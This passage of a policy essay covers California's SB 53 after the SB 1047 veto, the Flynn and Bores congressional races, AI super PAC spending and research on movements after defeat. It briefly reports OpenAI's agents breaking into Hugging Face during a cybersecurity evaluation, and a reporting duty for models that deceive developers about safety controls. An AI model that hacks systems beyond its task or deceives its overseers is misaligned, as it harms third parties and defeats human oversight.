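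Supporters did win some things with SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety plans and follow them, so the attorney general can penalize a company for breaking a promise that used to be voluntary, although the company still decides what to promise. Developers must also publish a report for each new model summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If a model deceives them about its own safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, they must report it. Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* calls this requirement a world first. Transformer observed that published plans could also help plaintiffs later by showing a jury what careful companies do.

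Losing the audits was more serious, because they would have been the main check on whether companies told the truth. After the veto, Kohler and Klaus had advised supporters to keep the old bill's "trust but verify" approach. The working group adopted the phrase, but the final law leaves the verifying largely to employees willing to speak up.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from these developers. AI safety advocates can therefore no longer turn to city councils on this subject, as California's nonsmoking activists did to recover from two statewide defeats.

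### The dispute over whistleblowers

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The September amendments limited the new protection to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, had both supported earlier drafts and told the San Francisco Public Press that they regretted the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' trade secrets.

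The newspaper itself went further in its criticism, reporting that the law generally protects people only after harm has occurred, except when they correctly predict a catastrophe. But under the law, a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable one. Employees outside safety roles also keep their general right under California law to report violations, including those of SB 53.

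The new protection does not cover an ordinary engineer who notices a danger that breaks no law, or an outside contractor hired to test a model. Without the audits, these are some of the people best placed to notice when a company is not following its published plan.

### What carried over

The campaign's capacity carried over mainly through Wiener, who had the seat, the staff and a reason to try again. He introduced the new bill little more than three months after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors, and the new Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety.

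Of the capacities that the SB 1047 campaign built, policy expertise survived best. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, repeats the opening findings with small changes and reuses much of the language on CalCompute. Much of the McCain tobacco bill survived its defeat in a similar way, but Wiener's SB 53 also includes new compromises.

The coalition also lasted. More than 50 organizations registered support for SB 53 in September 2025, including the state labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media and the University of California, a likely home for CalCompute. Anthropic, which had been cautious about the first bill, endorsed this one before it passed and gave Wiener's office technical advice. In a letter to the committee, the company wrote that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and praised the new bill for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates."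 These records list organizations, so they don't show how many people worked on both campaigns.

The 62 to 25 poll is harder to count as an asset. It gave supporters good evidence that the public was on their side, but it did not stop the veto, and a year later they still had to negotiate with the same governor. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, thought Newsom's need for money from the tech industry was "really the equation."

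The industry had also built political capacity. Transformer cites reporting that OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in the year before August 2025. That month, Meta started a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) for California, and other industry figures launched a larger one, Leading the Future. The super PACs were formed too late to stop SB 53, but they have since spent money on other fights.

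### The predictions made after the veto

Soon after the veto, Alexander listed reasons for optimism. Supporters had put their views on record and forced opponents to do the same, so "nobody will be able to lie" later about which side they had taken. Supporters had also earned respect from the left by standing up to technology companies, and had learned that most Californians agreed with them. Alexander predicted that they would win a policy victory the next year or soon after.

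He was right about the timing, although the victory was smaller than he seemed to expect. He was also mostly right about the left, since unions and progressive groups supported SB 53. But the actors' union and the magazine *Jacobin* had sided with the earlier bill's supporters before the veto. The campaign won those allies and would have done so even if Newsom had signed that bill.

The public record of who opposed SB 1047 is of less certain value. Meta opposed the bill, then called SB 53 "a positive step" when Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The bills were so different that holding both positions was not obviously dishonest. The text of SB 1047 proved more useful than that record because people could compare the later law with it.

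Alexander was wrong about compromise, because the governor who vetoed SB 1047 later signed a weaker bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, had proposed splitting it into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency, and thought a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible. Alexander replied that supporters had already weakened the bill a great deal without winning anyone over, and he asked who would change sides if they weakened it again.

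Ball's advice matches what Wiener did. SB 53 started with whistleblowers and CalCompute, then added transparency once the working group had endorsed it. In early September 2025 Ball, who had by then served as a White House adviser, estimated a 75 percent chance that Newsom would sign the bill that month. He doubted it would ease most people's worries about AI but did not think that made it worthless. He was too optimistic about audits, which failed even in a mild form that would have started five years later. He had also feared safety advocates would join unions and other critics of technology behind a sweeping anti-AI bill. Unions did join the coalition, but the bill they supported was narrower than the previous one.

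Some supporters had also warned the industry that it had rejected the gentlest bill it would ever see. The next bill was much gentler.

### Would the law have come anyway?

The working group is the clearest link between the two bills. Newsom announced it with the veto and needed it because he had just rejected a popular bill while agreeing with its aims. The group's report then made SB 53 hard for him to refuse, because Wiener could present the bill as the governor's own policy. The defeat helped because SB 1047 had come so close to becoming law. If it had died in committee, Newsom would have had little reason to appoint the group.

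Other pressures also pushed toward a transparency law. Before the veto, the leading companies had promised to publish safety policies. By September 2025, most of them had signed a European Union code of practice that requires such policies, although it lets companies keep parts of them private. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. The working group also reported growing evidence that AI models could help novices build weapons. Even without SB 1047, some American state would probably have passed a transparency law within a few years.

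The companies' softer attitude toward SB 53 is weak evidence that the first bill helped, because SB 53 was modest in its own right. It mostly required the largest developers to do what they were already doing, and it exempted nearly everyone else. The first bill may have made it look even more modest by comparison. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet wanted further changes, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

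In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate considered a version that tied the ban to federal money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop it. Wiener announced his expanded bill, SB 53, eight days later. If the moratorium had passed, SB 53 would have been either unenforceable or expensive for the state. SB 1047 may have made a moratorium more likely, because the moratorium's backers complained about a patchwork of state rules and SB 1047 was among the best-known examples. In December, President Trump revived the effort with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

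Supporters could also have asked for a transparency law in 2024 and perhaps had one a year sooner. The unanimous Senate vote for the early SB 53 is weak evidence for this, because the Senate had also passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 before the industry's campaign gathered force. A modest bill in 2024 would have lacked the working group's endorsement, and Newsom might have demanded that Wiener weaken that bill as well. SB 1047 probably led California to pass a law sooner by giving the governor a reason to produce an alternative, but it is much less clear that it made the law stronger.

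The 2024 fight may have been reasonable even if it did neither. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave SB 1047 a 33 percent chance of becoming law, Alexander reports. Suppose SB 53 is worth 40 percent as much as SB 1047, an invented figure, and that a law like SB 53 was certain to pass if nobody tried for more. By the earlier rule, and ignoring costs, fighting for the stronger bill still made sense if a loss would leave at least about a one in four chance of getting the weaker one. But the legislature had already passed SB 1047 by the time of that market estimate. If the bill's chance was only 15 percent when Wiener introduced it, a loss would have had to leave a nearly three in four chance of getting the weaker law for the fight to make sense.

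### The law in 2026

The law's first large test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Wiener called that gap a mistake.

The gap arose because the two texts define reportable incidents differently. SB 53 requires reports on four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside all of them. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would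 probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. It is impossible to know whether the stronger bill would have prevented the break-in.

Outsiders still have little official information about how the law works in practice. The state's first public summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and neither is the first review of which companies the law should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report that Cuéllar co-wrote, argues that how California carries out the law will matter well beyond the state.

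Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since followed with frontier AI laws of their own, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. But a weak first law can also limit later ones. In New York, industry lobbyists pressed the governor to replace the RAISE Act with text close to California's.

Demands for AI regulation are growing again in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to strengthen safeguards and slow the development of AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Lawmakers are also proposing independent audits again, which Wiener gave up to get SB 53 signed. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that they wanted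 to station auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

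## Two lost congressional campaigns: Carrick Flynn and Alex Bores

Scott Wiener kept his state senate seat after the governor vetoed SB 1047 and used it to try again, but a candidate who loses a race for Congress often has no office to work from. Carrick Flynn in Oregon in 2022 and Alex Bores in New York in 2026 both lost Democratic primaries for the House of Representatives. Both had large donors who worried about catastrophic risk, and after each loss some supporters said the campaign had still been worth it.

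### Flynn in Oregon

Flynn, who had co-founded GovAI, a research group on AI policy, ran on preventing pandemics. Many of his donors and volunteers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. His largest backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who funded a super PAC called Protect Our Future. By law, the super PAC could not coordinate with Flynn's campaign.

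Outside groups spent about $12.3 million for Flynn and $1.7 million for Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Salinas won the 17 May primary with about 37 percent of the vote. Flynn came second of nine candidates with 18 percent, or about 13,000 votes, so outside spending for him came to more than $900 per vote.

The money also provoked opposition. In April House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership in Congress, announced it would spend $1 million for Flynn. Bankman-Fried had given the PAC $6 million. Nearly all the other candidates denounced the decision, and little more than a week after House Majority PAC began spending, BOLD PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, started spending for Salinas. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that Flynn had been unlucky to face a candidate BOLD PAC wanted in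 Congress. Another commenter argued from the timing that Flynn's backers had provoked BOLD PAC. That is possible, but BOLD PAC might have helped Salinas anyway, and its late spending can hardly explain a two-to-one defeat.

### Was the information worth the money?

As the votes came in, Daniel Eth posted *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022) on the forum. He wrote that the information from the race might be valuable enough to outweigh its costs. He thought Flynn had suffered from weaknesses that a future candidate could fix in advance. Flynn had few local allies and little practice at talking like a politician, had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections. Eth guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they committed themselves to a community and practiced.

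One commenter replied that the lessons were obvious. He had found most of them within ten minutes of searching for tips on running for Congress, and he thought a Democratic strategist could have supplied the rest in half an hour. Another said it stung to hear people justify the spending by its information value when the money could have done so much elsewhere. Others answered that a campaign learns things that can't be found by searching, such as how many volunteers will turn up and how much money they can raise. That is true, but mostly the campaign's own staff learn these things, so the value depends on where the staff go next.

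Eth's optimism also relied heavily on Flynn's second-place finish. In a field of nine, a candidate can finish second with half the winner's votes, as Flynn did, so his placing is weak evidence that a better-prepared outsider would win.

Another forum member estimated the expected cost of winning the seat. Before the vote, forecasters had given Flynn about a 30 percent chance in the primary. If his chance would have been 5 percent without Bankman-Fried's $13 million, the money added 25 points. Assuming an 80 percent chance of winning in November, the expected cost of a seat was about $65 million. A critic replied that the size of the defeat suggested a true chance nearer 10 percent, in which case the money added only 5 points and the expected cost rises to $325 million. Neither figure accounts for the value of information gained from the campaign, but the gap between them shows how much the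 case for the campaign depended on a forecast made partly by people who wanted Flynn to win.

Some of those people had kept their doubts to themselves. One donor who had also made calls for the campaign wrote after the vote that he had noticed the hostile press, the shortage of local donors and a poll in which 26 percent of voters disliked Flynn and 7 percent disliked Salinas. He had said nothing for fear of hurting Flynn's chances. A campaign that discourages its supporters from reporting bad news will overestimate its chance of winning and learn less from a defeat.

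The sharpest criticism came from a local Democratic organizer, who counted fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, while Salinas had more than 750. She also objected to Protect Our Future's attack ads, which cost almost $1 million. One called Salinas a drug company lobbyist. A forum member who checked the ad's sources found that one of them described her work for public employee unions, and that the most likely drug company connection was a firm that had been one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 and later gave her campaign $250. The organizer feared the ads would help the Republican in November, but Salinas won by less than three points. Still, people who wanted Congress to prevent pandemics had spent heavily to attack the district's future representative. The organizer thought the money that donors outside Oregon gave Flynn would have achieved more if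 they had used it to win Salinas over, though one reply doubted this and nobody tested it.

### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's version would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Before signing the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated away that ban and most of the penalties, leaving a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

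By then Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a safely Democratic part of Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the super PAC network the AI industry had launched that August, announced it would try to stop him. The network wants light national AI rules that override state laws. Its largest donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The same month, two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards.

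On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by about 35 percent to 39 percent. The margin was about 5,000 votes, according to The Information.

### Who paid for the race

Federal filings list the outside spending by group. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) give totals that draw on these filings.

| Group | Position | Amount | Main source of money |
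|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.16 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | About $13 million | Public First Action and an affiliated super PAC |
| Other AI-focused groups | For Bores | About $6 million | Various donors, including the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen |

Their combined spending was about $27 million, a third of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races across the 2026 cycle. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave another $10 million to support Lasher, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

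Much of the money for Bores came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported spending $3.9 million on the race in a filing on 10 June, so it must have spent about $9 million in the last two weeks. Think Big (2026) had already spent $6.5 million by 10 June. The filings don't fully show where the money went. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Think Big and its Republican counterpart hid their real suppliers behind shell companies.

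Anthropic's share is also hard to determine. By August 2026, the company had given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money for elections. Even with such a condition, a gift that covers a group's other work frees its remaining money for ads. Individual employees also gave directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and another employee gave $290,000 to Dream NYC, a smaller group supporting Bores, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

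### What supporters said before and after

In April 2026 Eric Neyman, who was urging people worried about AI to donate to Bores, wrote that Bores had a 30 percent chance of winning, up from his estimate of 20 percent in October. He thought Leading the Future's attacks had raised that chance by bringing Bores national publicity. But he thought Bores would probably still lose, and the network could then claim credit, leading other politicians to avoid AI safety for fear of the same treatment. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him the attacks were already having this effect. He also expected politicians to learn very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, although the two results would be almost the same evidence of the network's strength.

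Bores also raised the stakes a week before the vote by writing that the race would send a message to every other politician, according to The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026).

After the loss, Carson told Politico that it was "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, he said the race had shown how much money the movement could raise and had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of both California bills, said the industry network had been frightening before the race but was unimposing afterward. Bores said in his concession speech that the example set that night was not the one his opponents had intended. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that people only need to spin when they don't succeed.

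Kovacevich has a point about Carson, who had spent about $13 million trying to win and described the benefits of losing only afterward. But the claim that the attack had backfired predates the defeat, so it did not begin as an excuse for losing. Neyman made it in April, WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* raised the possibility before the vote, and Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, called the attack a failure the day before anyone knew the result.

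It is harder to say how much the attack helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. That was seven months before the primary, when many voters had probably not heard of most of the candidates. Bores would have gained some support anyway as people learned who was running, and part of the rest came from the $19 million spent in his support.

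### What the super PACs did next

The first part of Neyman's two-part warning was wrong. Leading the Future barely claimed credit for the result. Its election-night statement endorsed "strong and smart guardrails" on AI and didn't mention Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

The network had the money for another attack. It ended June with $31.5 million, after moving $20 million to its two party arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was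 clearly not working.

This is the best evidence for Carson's "strategic victory," though the Bores race was only one reason for the retreat. Observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated public anger about data centers and jobs. Spending on safe seats is also an ordinary tactic, which the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had already used. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Counting the easy races let Fairshake advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. Leading the Future may have moved to safe seats partly to build a similar record.

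The race left Carson's side short of money for other candidates. At the end of June, the three super PACs tied to Public First had a total of about $2.1 million. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.5 million over the whole cycle by December. About 70 percent of that spending went to one candidate who lost. Public First Action could still raise more, and in July it announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress. That supports Carson's claim about fundraising, although the network was already raising large sums before the defeat.

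### The November elections

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, a result that pro-safety groups could reasonably celebrate. His opponent, Connie Chan, conceded the day after the election, according to Torrez and Seldon (2026), in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

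Wiener's victory shows that writing AI safety laws need not end a career. But it is weak evidence on whether Bores's defeat helped, because Wiener had represented San Francisco for years and was well known for other work, especially on housing. Some of the technology industry also wanted him to win. Public First supported him, but so did a separate super PAC, which Citation Needed lists as Abundant Future, with $4 million from Silicon Valley.

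Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general election race was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But in a tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network had lost, which suggests that the results reflected a bad night for Republicans more than voters' views on AI policy.

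### Did legislators back away from AI bills?

Neyman also predicted that a loss would frighten other politicians, but there is little public sign that it did. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate. Fiefia had criticized the AI super PACs during the campaign and told Axios that he would keep working on the issue. California's new proposal to put auditors inside AI companies also goes further than anything in SB 53.

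Not all of the industry's preferred candidates became opponents of regulation. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. Donalds later announced a federal bill to regulate data centers, and Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws, Jenkins reported.

These examples come only from politicians who spoke up, because a legislator who quietly decides against writing a bill leaves no record. The months after June also brought much stronger reasons to regulate AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI drew wide attention to the risk of extinction. If Bores's defeat made some legislators more cautious, these events may have hidden the effect. They would also have made AI a bigger political issue even without Bores's campaign,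 which weakens Carson's claim that the race had done so. AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in June polling cited by Rogelberg, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

### A Manhattan race with two supporters of the act

Lasher was the favorite for reasons that had little to do with AI. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and much of the local Democratic establishment supported him, and Bloomberg alone put in more money than Leading the Future spent. Kovacevich thought AI was not a top priority for most voters. On this reading, neither network decided the result, and Bores's defeat revealed little about whether voters would support a candidate who ran on AI safety.

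Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores he supported a moratorium on new data centers. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. People who wanted AI safety laws therefore had less at stake than in a race against an opponent of regulation. Bores would probably have devoted more time and expertise to the subject, but the pro-safety groups had spent $19 million on a race between two supporters of the RAISE Act.

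Their strongest reason to spend it was Leading the Future's threat. Once the network had named Bores as its target, leaving him to face the attack alone could have led other legislators to conclude that nobody would help them. The fight was partly forced on the movement, as the 2004 marriage votes had been. But the movement still chose how large its response would be, and by April Neyman thought the early attacks were already helping Bores.

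Money from the technology industry had become unpopular in itself. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He could treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike because both sides had paid for so many ads. Flynn had faced the same problem in Oregon, where local reporters described him mainly as the candidate with a crypto billionaire's money. Several people on the forum thought he would have done better with less of that money.

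### From Oregon to Manhattan

Bankman-Fried, the main donor behind Flynn's campaign, did not fund Bores's. His exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Protect Our Future depended on his money, so it could no longer use whatever its staff had learned about elections. Bores's donors, including employees of AI companies, had other sources of wealth, and many of them were responding to an attack on him.

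Bores fit the advice that Eth and others had drawn from Flynn's defeat. He lived in the area, held local office, and had written a law. But he won his Assembly seat the same year Flynn lost, so nobody can credit the Oregon campaign with preparing him. Flynn's defeat may have led donors to look for such a candidate, or they may have noticed Bores simply because he wrote the RAISE Act.

In both races, members of the same online communities published estimates of how much good a donation or a day's volunteering would do. Neyman's appeals for Bores were more careful than some of the appeals for Flynn. He called Bores an underdog, warned that a political donation could harm a career, and advised volunteers to begin with voters they already knew. His estimate of the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point rose from $85,000 in October 2025 to nearly $350,000 by April, partly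 because so many others were already spending.

Less of the practical skill seems to have carried over. One first-time Bores canvasser, who lived in New York about a fifth of the time, told Neyman they felt unprepared when voters brought up local disputes. Oregonians had complained about the same kind of outsider four years earlier. Researchers have not traced staff or volunteers from Flynn's campaign to Bores's the way Kreiss traced Howard Dean's staff, so there is no count of how many worked on both.

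One method that did change was attacking the opponent. Protect Our Future had attacked Salinas, but as of 4 June 2026 the groups supporting Bores had reported no spending against Lasher, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. That left them with a better chance of working with the winner. The written record of the Oregon race was also still in use in June 2026, when a forum post called "Coming Around To Political Donations" linked to Eth's list of lessons.

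Of the groups that supported Bores, Public First has the best-documented activity since his defeat. It has kept raising money and supporting candidates, but it existed before he needed its help, so it is not capacity that his campaign built. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers formed in June with support from technology workers, spent $285,000 on Bores and had nearly $400,000 left at the end of the month. There is no public evidence that another campaign has used Bores's lists of donors and volunteers. Because he could not run for Congress and the Assembly at once, he is due to leave the legislature at the end of 2026, and New York's AI safety advocates will lose the legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law.

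## What studies of many defeats show

People remember Barry Goldwater's defeat because Ronald Reagan later won, and California's vetoed AI safety bill because the governor signed a weaker one a year later. Few people write histories of defeats that led to nothing. This survivorship bias can make almost anything the eventual winners did after losing look like the reason they recovered.

Suppose that 100 campaigns lose and 20 of them win at a later attempt. All 20 kept their staff after the defeat, but so did 60 of the other 80. A historian who interviews only the 20 winners could conclude that keeping staff was decisive, even though most of the campaigns that kept their staff did not go on to win.

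| | Later won | Never won | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept staff | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Lost staff | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The historian found that 100 percent of winners had kept their staff. A campaign deciding whether to pay people through a lean year needs the figures in the last column instead. In this example, keeping staff does seem to help, but three out of four campaigns that kept their staff never won.

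Keeping staff would look nearly as important in the winners' stories even if it made no difference. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns won, and 16 of the 20 winners and 64 of the 80 losers kept their staff. The campaigns that kept staff then won 20 percent of the time (16 of 80), as did those that lost staff (4 of 20). A historian who studied only the winners would still find that four in five had kept their staff.

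Even the right comparison can mislead. Staff may stay with a campaign because they can see that it will probably win next time, so good prospects may explain both why they stayed and why the campaign later won. Small samples can also mislead. If campaigns without staff each had a 10 percent chance of winning, a group of 20 would still produce no winners about one time in eight.

The remedy is to start with a group of losers and follow all of them, whatever happens next. For legislation, a researcher would list every bill on a subject that died in a given year, then record which ones came back and what happened to them. Daniel Kreiss used this approach in his count of presidential campaign staff. Other researchers have followed protesters, candidates, entrepreneurs and scientists, though the outcomes they measured are often very different from a political victory.

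### Who stays active after a loss

Tausch and Becker (2012), in *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action*, surveyed German students who were protesting against university tuition fees. They surveyed them again after a new center-left government had abolished the fees and a later lawsuit challenging fees as unconstitutional had failed, which meant a future government could bring them back. Students who were angrier about the lawsuit were more willing to protest in the future, even after the researchers allowed for how willing they had been at the start. Pride in the abolition of fees was linked to willingness indirectly, because prouder students had more faith in the movement's power, and students with more faith were more willing to act.

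Only 98 of the 189 students who had agreed to a second survey completed it, as Becker and Tausch note in a later review, although those who dropped out had given similar answers the first time. The survey measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many students protested again. The students had also just won, and the lawsuit put that victory at risk, which may be easier to get angry about than a long run of defeats. Because every student had lived through the same two events, the survey can show which students reacted with determination, but not whether the failure made students in general more or less active.

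Experiments can compare failure with success directly. Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics*, combined nine of them, with 1,663 participants who had views on subjects such as abortion, immigration and gas mining. Each participant read a scenario in which they had joined a protest, either conventional or radical, that had succeeded or failed. The researchers were testing a model called DIME, after four possible reactions to failure:

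- Disidentification: people stop feeling that they belong to the movement.
- Innovation: they try different tactics.
- Moralization: they come to see the cause as more of a moral duty.
- Energization: they work harder.

*New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters* (Dolan, 2022) reports that failure increased both disidentification and the desire to redouble efforts. An average would have hidden this split between people who were leaving and people who wanted to try harder. Participants thought of more new strategies when conventional protests failed, but fewer when radical protests failed. Failure also made people more willing to use radical tactics, though the effect was small and varied between causes. Participants imagined a failed protest for only a few minutes, which is a mild experience compared with losing a campaign after working on it in the evenings for a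 year.

*How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* uses surveys of 420 supporters and 419 opponents of same-sex marriage, taken before and after Australia's 2017 national vote, which the supporters won with 61.6 percent. The supporters reacted much alike, but the opponents split into four groups. Some gave up, some partly withdrew, some carried on as before and some looked for new methods. Before the vote, these groups had differed in how strongly they identified with their side, how much they thought it could achieve and how angry they were. If this pattern is general, much of what determines who stays is in place before a campaign loses, which supports Hahrie Han's case for training people during a campaign instead of only collecting their names.

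Activists may be more resilient after a defeat because resilient people are more likely to become activists, rather than because taking part makes them resilient. In *When social movements fail or succeed*, Carvacho, González and colleagues (2023) gave 368 Chilean students who identified with the country's student movement an invented report that described it as a success, described it as a failure, or took no position. After reading that it had failed, students who took part in its actions became more willing to act again, while those who had only sympathized became less willing. But these students had decided for themselves whether to take part. In a second experiment, with 169 people and a fictitious environmental group, the researchers decided who took part, and those people were less willing to do so again.

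Losing a campaign may also be easier to bear than feeling that the whole cause is failing. Yip, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *I Get Knocked Down but I Get Up Again*, expected people who held a cause as a personal value to cope better with failure, but their first two studies did not show this. Supporters with this commitment later identified more strongly with their side, but to a similar degree whether it had won or lost. Such samples also shrink quickly. The first study began with 839 Australians around the marriage vote, but only 386 had taken any action, and 200 of those did not answer the second survey.

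For the third study, the researchers recruited 377 American supporters of climate action. Some read that a campaign for a fossil fuel commitment at a United Nations conference had succeeded or failed, and others read the same about the climate movement as a whole. Personal commitment did most to keep people attached to the movement when the single campaign had failed. Leaders who lose a bill may therefore do well to describe the loss as the failure of one campaign rather than of the movement. But participants answered minutes after reading a short text. The researchers also developed the idea only after the first two studies had not produced the results they hoped for, although they registered the prediction before testing it again.

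Interviews with former members can reveal what surveys of current members miss. *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* covers current and former members of three California organizations. They differed most in how much they believed their organization could bring about change, and burnout or overwork was among the main obstacles to staying. But people who quit may lose that belief afterward, or give its loss as their reason because it is easier to admit than boredom.

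Experimenters cannot make real activists lose hundreds of times, so Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated failure in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*. They used data from the DIME experiments to set the reactions of 1,000 simulated protesters on a social network. At each of 10,000 steps, an authority announces that the protest has succeeded or failed. Protesters who hear that it failed can decide that it succeeded, on their own or because enough of their neighbors think so.

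When the authority announced failure 80 percent of the time and protesters found it hard to see failure as success, 79 percent ended up inactive but inclined toward radical tactics. Another 14 percent kept protesting by conventional means. When the authority announced failure 20 percent of the time and protesters could easily see failure as success, about 45 percent were active, and nearly all the rest were sympathizers who favored conventional tactics. A population that could easily see failure as success stayed active even when the authority nearly always refused it.

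That last result partly follows from how the model works, since protesters who count a failure as a success react as though they had succeeded. The authority's responses also do not depend on what protesters do, so the model cannot show whether persistence ever wins anything. The model also leaves out counter-mobilization, such as the one that followed the Hawaii marriage case.

### Coming second instead of third

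Losing candidates often hope that being better known will help them next time. *The Runner-Up Effect* (Anagol and Fujiwara, 2014) compared candidates in Brazil, India and Canada who barely came second with those who just missed second and came third. The two groups are similar on average and neither takes office, so any later difference between them should come from the ranking itself. The effects of ranking were clearest in the two largest sets of elections.

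| | Ran in the next election | Won the next election |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors, close third | 30.3% | 9.5% |
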